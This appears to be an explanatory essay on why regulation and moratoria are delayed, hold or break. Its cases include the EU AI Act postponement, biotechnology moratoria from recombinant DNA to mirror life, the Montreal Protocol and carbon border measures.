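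The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in standards and national arrangements, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems anyway, and that the Union delayed the duties without fixing this. Companies had also pressed for a delay. The missing standards were a real obstacle, but they do not fully explain how the postponement was designed. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the member states kept those dates but dropped the earlier start, so the duties will not apply sooner even if the standards are ready soon.

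### When the rule arrives after the technology has moved

Waiting can be useful, because people learn what a technology does by watching it in use. David Collingridge described the drawback, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but does not yet know which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He recalled that a British royal commission on the motor car, early in the twentieth century, thought the car's worst problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time traffic and exhaust fumes turned out to matter more, cities had grown up around the car.

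Entrenchment also increases the number of parties that must agree to a rule. If a rule for a young technology needs the agreement of ten parties, and each is 95 per cent likely to agree, it has a 60 per cent chance of passing. Once 70 parties have a stake and must agree, the chance is 3 per cent. Some shipowners are still ordering ships that run on conventional fuel, and a ship often sails for more than twenty years, so each time a session is postponed, more owners have something to lose from a strict rule.

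Officials sometimes fail to act even when they have been warned of a harm. Public health scientists warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale, but American officials let sales continue for decades. Collingridge advised preferring choices that people can easily reverse once they discover a mistake. The periodic review that states are considering for the shipping rules would give them regular chances to correct mistakes.

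A rule can also become obsolete before it is approved. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, published the year before ChatGPT was released, had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added one during the negotiations. The 2026 bans responded to image generators that had spread since the Act was adopted. The last high-risk duties will apply in August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

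Bowen's advice to keep trying works less well under these conditions. Suppose a rule has a 40 per cent chance of approval each year, and that in each year up to and including the year of approval, the technology may change so much that the rule misses the main danger. A patient proposer will almost certainly get the rule approved eventually, but it may no longer address that danger.

| Yearly chance that the technology outgrows the rule | Chance that the rule passes while it still fits |
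|---|---|
| 5% | 88% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 50% | 29% |

In the last row, a rule can fail even if nobody opposes it. Legislators can make this less likely by setting the aim in law and letting a regulator update the technical details. Updates then don't have to go through the full procedure, but this gives more power to the regulator, which companies may then try to capture.

### What vetoes and delay protect

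Some blocked measures should fail. Suppose that 30 per cent of proposed rules are harmful and that a rule passes only if every reviewer approves it. Each reviewer rejects a harmful rule half the time and a good one a tenth of the time.

| Reviewers | Good rules that pass | Harmful share of the rules that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 19% |
| 3 | 73% | 7% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% |

Three reviewers stop most of the harmful rules, along with a moderate share of the good ones. Ten stop nearly all of the harmful rules but also two thirds of the good ones. The right number depends on whether a bad rule does more damage than the absence of a good one, and on how easily legislators could repeal a bad rule. Reviewers who miss the same problems add delay without catching many more mistakes.

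A veto also protects people whom a majority could outvote. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1962 that under unanimity nobody has to accept a decision that leaves them worse off, though decisions take more time and effort to reach as more people must agree. Small states have reason to value this protection. Tonga, for example, has expressed a "fundamental concern" about parts of the new shipping outline, and the consensus rule that let Russia weaken the text on autonomous weapons would also let Tonga block a text. Military powers can add that a weapons treaty does little unless the states with the weapons accept it. That is a good reason to seek their consent, but a weak reason to let a single state prevent the others from starting to negotiate.

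The AI Act is a more ordinary example of useful delay. Enforcing the high-risk duties in August 2026 would have made companies pay for compliance before the standards were published, and some would have had to redo the work.

Whether delay increases or reduces risk depends on what the law allows in the meantime. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for more evidence that it was safe. While she waited, doctors elsewhere found that the drug caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application. American law required approval before the drug could go on sale, so her delay kept it off the market. Frontier AI companies in the United States need no such approval to release a model, so they can go ahead while a safety rule is stalled.

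## Biotechnology moratoria: which held, which broke, and why

Unlike new drugs, most laboratory experiments need no official approval, so biologists who think an experiment is too dangerous have to persuade their colleagues or funders to stop it. Sometimes the result is a moratorium, a temporary halt that is either agreed or imposed. Since 1974, scientists or governments have tried moratoria on recombinant DNA, heritable genome editing, gain-of-function research and mirror life. These differed in who could break them, what a violator would gain, who could detect and punish violations, and what was supposed to end them.

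### Recombinant DNA: a short halt with a task attached

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues joined DNA from different sources and put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Other biologists worried that bacteria carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus might escape and infect people, and nobody knew how likely that was.

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, including Berg, Baltimore, Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards": giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder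 of medical research, to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting.

That meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. About 150 people came, most of them molecular biologists. They agreed to replace the halt with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, describes these rules as the model for the NIH guidelines of June 1976, which set four levels of physical containment.

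There is no record of anyone breaking the halt on certain recombinant DNA experiments. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and many of them depended on NIH grants. Biologists gain from an experiment mainly by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden one would have exposed the author. Waiting also required little sacrifice, because only seven months passed between the letter and Asilomar, and most other work with recombinant DNA could continue.

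The guidelines faced more pressure than the halt had. In early 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, was competing to clone the rat insulin gene and used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The guidelines applied only to federally funded scientists. Congress considered extending them to industry in 1977, but many biologists lobbied against the bills and none passed. By then experts were concluding that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was very hard to make dangerous. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions.

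Asilomar is often cited as a model, including by people who want a pause in AI development, but critics have long objected to who attended and what they discussed. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, temporarily halted the riskier experiments while a panel of residents studied them. The panel largely accepted the NIH's rules but added some of its own, so consulting the public did not have to stop the research.

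The organisers also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly expanding the weapons programme that the Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop. The narrow agenda did help a large meeting reach agreement in four days. Experiments could show whether laboratory bacteria survived in the human gut, but they could not have settled whether states would misuse the method.

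### Heritable genome editing: a halt without an agreed end

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so the child can pass the changes on. It became a practical prospect after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap method of cutting DNA at a chosen place. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. They did not say how anyone would measure that consensus or who would declare it.

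The advice soon became less clear. In 2017 the American national academies concluded that clinical trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases, under strict conditions. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, cited their report in his application for ethical approval. In November 2018, on the eve of the second summit, in Hong Kong, he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The edits had little medical purpose, since doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father from passing HIV to his child.

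The summit's organisers condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. According to Reuters' *Chinese court sentences 'gene-editing' scientist to three years in prison*, state media said that he and his collaborators had forged ethical review papers. MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui faces three years in prison for CRISPR babies* (2019) adds that the trial was secret and that he was fined about $425,000 and barred from working in reproductive medicine again. A third edited child had been born by then. He Jiankui was out of prison by April 2022, according to Makowski's *China Sentences Gene-Editing Scientist to Three Years in Jail*.

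No one was watching for violations of the halt on heritable human genome editing. Chinese investigators said He Jiankui had raised his own money and deliberately avoided supervision. Several foreign scientists knew or suspected what he was doing and did not stop him. He seems to have wanted recognition as a pioneer, which required him to reveal the experiment, but by then the gene-edited twins had been born. The need to publish had deterred violations of the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments because colleagues' disapproval could ruin the recognition a scientist hoped to gain, but it did not deter He Jiankui because he expected applause.

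In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical uses of heritable genome editing. Governments would voluntarily pledge to allow no such use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave notice, consulted others, and judged that the use was justified and had broad support at home. Paul Berg, the first signatory of the 1974 letter, also signed this call. David Baltimore, the second signatory of that letter and chair of the 2015 summit, did not support it. He thought the word "moratorium" implied rigid rules that would be hard to reverse. Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, preferred strict regulation to a halt that she thought could last indefinitely. Other critics pointed out that many countries already banned the practice, and that a person willing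 to forge ethics papers was unlikely to respect a moratorium.

The proposal partly met Baltimore and Doudna's objections, since it had a fixed term and described what would follow. The objection about rule-breakers is stronger. A moratorium could still have changed what the colleagues who knew of He Jiankui's plans felt obliged to do, but only if it had specified whom they should inform. No global moratorium followed. The Center for Genetics and Society complained in *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable* (2020) that scientists and ethicists had moved from asking whether to edit embryos to planning how.

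In May 2025 three organisations called for a ten-year halt to heritable human genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They represent scientists and companies that develop gene and cell therapies for people already born, so their members have a commercial as well as an ethical reason to prevent a scandal that would damage the whole field. BioNews notes that the statement has no legal force. That November, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the call in response to companies trying to normalise the practice.

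Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) lists three American start-ups that had shown interest in editing embryos: Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. By September she was testing its technology on cells in New York, as Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*.

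According to Undark, the medical market for embryo editing is small because most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can have several embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and choose a healthy one. Editing would help only when every embryo would inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders put the number of such births in the United States at fewer than a dozen a year. The need is greater in sub-Saharan Africa, where perhaps thousands of couples would pass sickle cell disease to all their children.

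Enhancement could bring in far more money than medical use. A company that charged $100,000 for each of a dozen medical cases a year would earn $1.2 million. About 96,000 American births in 2023 followed IVF. If the parents of one in twenty of those children paid $20,000 for an edit that promised a taller or smarter child, sales would be $96 million. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, the biologist Max Berry said that enhancement was the only real use. Intelligence depends on many genes and on upbringing, and experts doubt that editing could raise it much, but a company could sell such an edit before anyone knew whether it worked.

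In the United States, the main barrier to trials involving edited embryos is a provision that Congress has attached to its spending bills every year for about a decade, which stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering them. Private licences are another barrier. The Broad Institute controls base and prime editing, two newer methods that make fewer errors, and its licences prohibit using them to modify the human germline.

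Each barrier has a possible way around it. Before it closed, Manhattan Genomics said it was lobbying to revise the spending clause. Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use unapproved treatments, as an alternative, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. Origin Genomics said at its launch that it would operate only in the United States and under independent ethical review, but Undark cites a report that Preventive considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Berry suggested that a well-funded team could implant edited embryos in another country within 12 to 24 months. The societies behind the 2025 call think the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

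A major technical difficulty is that CRISPR may edit some cells of an embryo and not others. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they cannot be sure about the rest. Progress on the editing itself has still made some scientists more eager for a formal halt. In June 2026, after a laboratory at Columbia University reported new results with base editing, *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, 2026) called for a temporary moratorium. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) restated the case for waiting at least ten years and tied the end of the halt to ethical and legal frameworks that do not yet exist.

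Governments have not agreed on international oversight of heritable gene editing. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson were still asking for credible oversight in October. South Africa's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), a national dialogue on whether to allow the practice began in October 2026. No scientist has announced another edited birth since He Jiankui did, but the 2015 test of "broad societal consensus" is no easier to apply now.

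### Gain-of-function research: a halt imposed by the funder

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Much of it is harmless, but some could make a dangerous pathogen more dangerous. Supporters defend this work as a way to recognise threats early and prepare vaccines. Critics think the information is rarely worth the risk that the pathogen will escape.

In January 2012 leading influenza researchers agreed to stop some of this work for 60 days, and they kept to the halt for about a year. The American government imposed the next halt through its funding. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories that year, it announced that it would stop funding certain studies of influenza and of the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. The NIH counted 21 projects initially covered by the pause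 and later exempted ten of them, partly because virologists had argued that the pause was delaying work useful for public health.

The government had said the pause would last until it had studied the risks and benefits and written a new policy. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after just over three years, and adopted a framework under which a federal panel would review the most dangerous proposals before they were funded. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first few years. Funding agencies decided which proposals to send it, and critics complained that the public could not see who was on the panel or how it reached its decisions.

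A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but President Trump ordered a replacement that month. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directed officials to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The NIH stopped accepting applications for such work within days, while other agencies had issued no instructions by 9 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The replacement policy was due in early September 2025, but the libertarian magazine *Reason* (2025) reported that the White House had missed the deadline.

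The policy finally came, dated 20 July 2026. The United States Government (2026) bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways and that could seriously damage society. The ban is permanent, with no end date or test for lifting it. Research that might fall under the ban needs a recommendation from a single independent review body, which agencies had to set up within 90 days. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to appoint their own review committees. All federally funded research that might fall under the ban has been suspended since the 2025 order and remains suspended until the new procedures are in place.

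Earlier policies relied mainly on a list of regulated pathogens. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a new policy that judges research by its possible consequences. This can cover a danger that nobody thought to list, but it gives researchers more room to disagree about what the rule covers. The policy also relies on self-reporting. Each lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the policy, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If it audits the full quarter, a scientist who submits one false answer a year has a 68 per cent chance of an audit within four years, though reviewers would still have to recognise the falsehood. The penalties include loss of current funding and up to five years without federal money for life sciences.

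These penalties matter little to a company or foundation that never wanted a grant. Institutions that receive federal money must report dangerous work that others pay for, but institutions that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges that stopping all such work in the United States would require a new law. Purely computational research is generally allowed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials are to monitor the use of AI in biology rather than ban it.

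### Mirror life: stopping before anyone can start

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins are built from left-handed components and natural DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. No one has made one, but in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that they would not be dangerous, and that funders refuse to support attempts. Some of the scientists had hoped to make a mirror cell themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had received public money for work towards one and gave up the goal.

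The warning about mirror bacteria spread quickly. *Alerte à la biologie miroir* (CNRS Le journal) and *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describe how scientists in several countries responded. A Think Global Health article by researchers who worked on the issue reports that nearly 100 researchers backed a call for caution after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the original Asilomar conference. The article adds that, to its writers' knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

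Some scientists doubt the danger. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI 2025) quotes a researcher named Perrin, who said the warning paid too little attention to how immune systems could respond, what makes a bacterium harmful, and the drugs that might kill mirror bacteria. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who worked on the warning, replied that an escape could devastate the world, so everyone needed to agree on how to proceed. Perrin's points bear on how likely a disaster is, but they don't give anyone a reason to build the organism, which has few known uses.

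The practical disagreement is about which research leading toward a mirror cell to stop. Mirror proteins could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 2024 group wanted that work to continue. Yet some of the same tools could eventually help someone build a mirror cell. BBC Science Focus describes how hard it is to decide where to draw the line, and quotes a March 2026 warning from the UN's scientific advisory board that further progress could cut the cost of creating mirror life and increase "the range of actors" able to try. Drawing the line close to the finished organism allows useful chemistry to continue but leaves less time to respond if someone crosses it.

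People also disagree about what the discussion of mirror life is for. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists are pushing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice, 2025) reports that participants at an October 2025 meeting in Washington mostly discussed how oversight and public dialogue could develop alongside the science. The American policy of July 2026 went further than either discussion by counting the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which federal agencies may not fund.

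The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, sees a rare opportunity. Scientists are probably at least ten years from making mirror bacteria, the benefits seem small, and leading scientists in China agree with colleagues elsewhere about the risk. Anyone who released such an organism would also be in danger from it. These conditions make restraint easier, but they also make the halt shallow, in the sense that Downs and his colleagues applied to treaties, because scientists have given up something that none of them could yet do and few still wanted to do.

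### Few actors, strong funders and distant profits

A common explanation is that moratoria hold when few people could break them, funders can punish those who do, and profits are a long way off.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Heritable editing, since 2015 | Gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | Mirror life, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could break it | A small number of specialised laboratories | Any team with CRISPR skills and access to IVF | Laboratories with private or foreign money | Nobody yet |
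| What they would gain | A publication ahead of rivals | Fame, and later perhaps a market in enhancement | Scientific results, but rarely a product | Fame, and little else so far |
| Who could detect and punish it | Colleagues, journals and the NIH | Courts in some countries, usually after the event | Federal agencies, for work they funded | Funders and colleagues |
| What was to end it | A study of the hazards and an international meeting | Proof of safety and "broad societal consensus" | A risk review and a new policy | Evidence that mirror bacteria would be safe |
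| What happened | It held until Asilomar | He Jiankui broke it in 2018 | It held for federally funded work | It has held so far |

The number of actors matters, but so does how long they have to hold back. Suppose each laboratory capable of a forbidden experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of performing it in any year. The chance that none of them does so is then:

| Laboratories | Seven months | Three years | Ten years |
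|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 94% | 82% |
| 200 | 89% | 55% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 5% | Less than 0.01% |

Two hundred equally careful laboratories would probably all observe a halt as short as the one before Asilomar, but at least one would probably break a halt that lasted ten years. The biologists of 1974 may therefore have been no more responsible than those of 2018, because there were fewer of them and they had less time to break the halt. A long halt needs a way to keep the yearly chance of a violation very low or to stop the number of capable laboratories from growing.

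Funders' leverage is the best-supported explanation for why some moratoria held and others broke. The 2014 funding pause stopped work that many virologists wanted to continue, so it is better evidence that outside pressure works than a halt scientists chose themselves. The scientist responsible for the breach in heritable editing had raised his own money, and the start-ups now interested in such editing rely on private investors. The Broad Institute's licences suggest that owners of an essential tool can sometimes restrict its use as funders would, though a company willing to work abroad may be hard to sue.

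The evidence on profits is weaker. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the technique had no practical application yet but confidently predicted one. Stanford University applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt, and Boyer helped to found Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH issued its guidelines. The prospect of profit did not break the halt, because a company could earn the same money a few months later. He Jiankui, by contrast, had no market in sight. The gain from acting now instead of later seems to predict violations better than how far off the profits are, and a scientist can gain a great deal from being first even if he expects to earn nothing from it.

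Four cases cannot establish any of this. The conditions tend to occur together, so we cannot separate their effects. A technique that few people have mastered, for instance, is usually also far from the market. It is also easy to find an explanation that fits. If each halt had an even chance of holding whatever its circumstances, a theory that predicted all four outcomes would be entirely right one time in sixteen. With five unrelated theories, the chance that at least one would be entirely right is 28 per cent. The four cases are also well known, partly because scientists argued about them in public.

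Successful restraint often leaves no record. A biologist who drops a dangerous project doesn't publish a paper about it, and neither does one who carries it out in secret. Even when a technology appears unused, it is hard to tell why. Nobody has shown that they have cloned a person in the thirty years since the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Legal bans, the high failure rate of cloning and the lack of demand could each explain that.

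## Incentives that have made restraint hold

The chemical industry provides the clearest example of successful restraint. In the 1980s, factories made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited these gases, and by November 2026 its members had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. All countries share one ozone layer, so free riding should have been as tempting as it is in climate policy.

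### How the Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) originally required members to hold their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Members could tighten these limits by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone, provided the majority accounted for at least half of members' consumption. Later decisions turned the cuts into a near-total ban.

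The treaty also restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from them within a year, and later to stop importing products that contained the chemicals. From 1993, a member that exported CFCs to a non-member had to count them as its own consumption. A non-member could avoid the import bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits, so the penalty fell on countries that refused to cut.

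In the earlier example of Barrett's treaty game, with 100 countries, a cost of 3.5 and a benefit of 1, only four countries join without penalties. A country that leaves a full treaty saves 3.5 and loses 1, so any penalty above 2.5 would keep it in. If each member's trade ban cost an outsider 0.05 and cost the members nothing, bans by the 99 remaining members would cost the country 4.95, enough to keep it in.

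| Members so far | An outsider gets | It would get by joining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 28.5 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 70 | 66.5 | 67.5 |
| 99 | 94.05 | 96.5 |

Once more than 50 countries have joined, every remaining outsider does better by joining. Full membership is then stable, and the total payoff rises from 386 to 9,650. But the treaty with four members is also stable, so the penalty has turned the dilemma into an assurance game. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the same tipping point in the real treaty, where each new member shrank the refrigerant market open to outsiders.

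A minimum-participation clause helps countries reach the tipping point. The Montreal Protocol would take effect only after at least eleven ratifications by parties accounting for two thirds of world consumption in 1986. A country could therefore ratify early without risking having to cut alone. It also gained little by waiting, because latecomers had to meet the limits already in force. The protocol took effect on schedule in January 1989. In the example, a clause requiring 60 members would protect early signers and start the treaty beyond its tipping point, while a clause requiring 30 would start it where outsiders still gain by staying out.

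Poorer countries needed payments as well as the threat of a ban. Suppose that, for 30 of the 100 countries, acting costs 7 instead of 3.5. Each of the 30 gets 93 in a full treaty and 94.05 outside it, so it leaves despite the ban. A payment of 2 raises its payoff inside to 95, so it stays. Paying all 30 costs each of the other 70 countries about 0.86, much less than they gain from the extra members.

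The Montreal Protocol let developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person delay the limits by ten years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a ten-year delay reduces the present value of a cost by 39 per cent, and it also allowed time for cheaper substitutes to be developed. The 1987 text was vague about funding, but in 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the costs of compliance in poorer ones. China and India, which had not signed in 1987, joined in 1991 and 1992. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund's next three years, nearly half of it left over from earlier contributions.

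A threat works only if countries expect others to carry it out. The Montreal Protocol's threat to ban CFC imports from non-members was more credible than a threat to dissolve the treaty, because the ban would keep production from moving to countries that could sell the chemicals back to members. Barrett (2008) reports in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that members never had to impose the trade restrictions.

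The ozone layer has begun to recover. The encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol* gives projections of a return to 1980 levels by about 2040 in much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, reported that unusual polar winds made that year's ozone hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The hole would have been even larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

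Members have also cheated, or failed to control companies that did. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after inspections there. In 2026 members were still trying to explain why the air contained more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports implied. HFCs, which replaced many of the older chemicals, also warm the climate, so members agreed in 2016 to phase them down. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

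### Was the ozone layer easier to save?

Ozone may have been an easier problem than most. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion and the New York Times* (2019) points out that the same few firms made the harmful chemicals and had the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997) argues that international rules offered the largest of these firms, the American company DuPont, new and more profitable markets just as CFCs were becoming less profitable. The ozone rules let the companies with the most to lose sell a replacement, whereas a rule on power stations would require coal companies to give up their business.

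The benefits to each country were also high. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) notes that some countries, including the United States, would have gained from acting alone to protect the ozone layer. The United States therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Its government estimated that its own cuts would cost $21 billion in the long run. It put the benefit at about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone and $3.6 trillion if the other members acted too, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. These estimates depend on the value placed on a life, but even a large error would leave the benefit above the cost.

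This explains why the United States led, but not why nearly everyone followed. Many countries had no company like DuPont, and populations with darker skin have much less skin cancer. China and India joined after the fund was set up, which suggests that money mattered, but they also faced the threat of trade restrictions. Because members never imposed those restrictions, nobody can measure how many countries joined to avoid them. Barrett accepts that the starting conditions were unusually favourable, but thinks the treaty made a huge difference and that the problem looks easy only in hindsight. The treaty also helped create one of those conditions, because a company will invest more in a substitute once it knows the original is being withdrawn.

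### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar penalty for climate policy. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from outsiders. Other economists had suggested taxing imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. Nordhaus thought such duties would miss too many emissions. American coal power stations, for instance, emit a great deal, but the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity.

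He tested the idea in a model with 15 regions, four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates. In one example, the other rich countries have formed a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne, and the United States is deciding whether to join.

| Annual effect on the United States | If it joins | If it stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
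| 4 per cent tariff | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price, and a club that began with the rich countries of the Kyoto Protocol always collapsed. With tariffs, the result depended on how much the club required of its members.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all join | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Full with low tariffs |
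| $25 | 18% | Six regions stay out at a 1% tariff; full from about 2 or 3% |
| $50 | 36% | About three regions at a 2% tariff, 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About four regions at a 9% tariff; not full even at 10% |

The club fails at high carbon prices because the cost of cutting emissions rises faster than the size of the cut, while the loss from a given tariff stays the same. Under the simplest cost assumption in the paper, a cut four times as deep costs sixteen times as much. This limit is serious because Nordhaus took about $24 as his central estimate of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide, but in 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put it at $190.

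The model also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. In the American example, $36.7 billion of the gain from joining comes from taxing outsiders' exports. If retaliation wiped out that sum and changed nothing else, the United States would still gain from joining, but only $7.4 billion. Nordhaus wanted countries to amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, which would take an international agreement. He warned that the plan could endanger the open trading system and presented it as an extended example, not a treaty proposal. Barrett adds that severe penalties are less believable, and that a few countries would lack the legitimacy to decide what all the others must do. Large economies can also threaten tariffs to oppose restraint, as the United States did in 2025 against supporters of the shipping rules.

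Iverson (2024) modelled a less demanding version with two tiers. The United States and the European Union form the first tier, and other countries avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price. This produces four and a half times as much abatement as countries would carry out on their own, but only a third of the efficient amount. It also requires the willing participation of the United States, which has left the Paris Agreement.

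### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism resembles the duties that Nordhaus rejected. Since 1 January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge on the emissions from making them, at the price European producers pay in the Union's carbon market. They will start paying for their 2026 imports in February 2027, by buying certificates. Importers of less than 50 tonnes a year are exempt for most of these goods, and so are imports from Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland, which are part of the European carbon market or linked to it.

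The charge starts low because European factories still receive free allowances. Under the timetable in force when charging began, the discount for these allowances shrinks from 97.5 per cent of a benchmark in 2026 to nothing in 2034. If the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the carbon price is €80, the charge on steel from a foreign mill that matches the benchmark is €2.80 a tonne in 2026 and €112 in 2034. For a mill that emits two tonnes per tonne of steel, the charge is about €51 in 2026 and €160 in 2034.

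Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad from the European charge. A government whose exporters face the charge can introduce its own carbon price and keep the money at home. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to create a carbon market, partly because of the charge. But the charge protects European factories from dirtier competitors more than it punishes free riders. A country owes nothing for coal it burns to supply its own cities, and a steelmaker can send its cleanest output to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. India, China and Russia have still objected to the charge as protectionism.

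### When nobody knows where the danger begins

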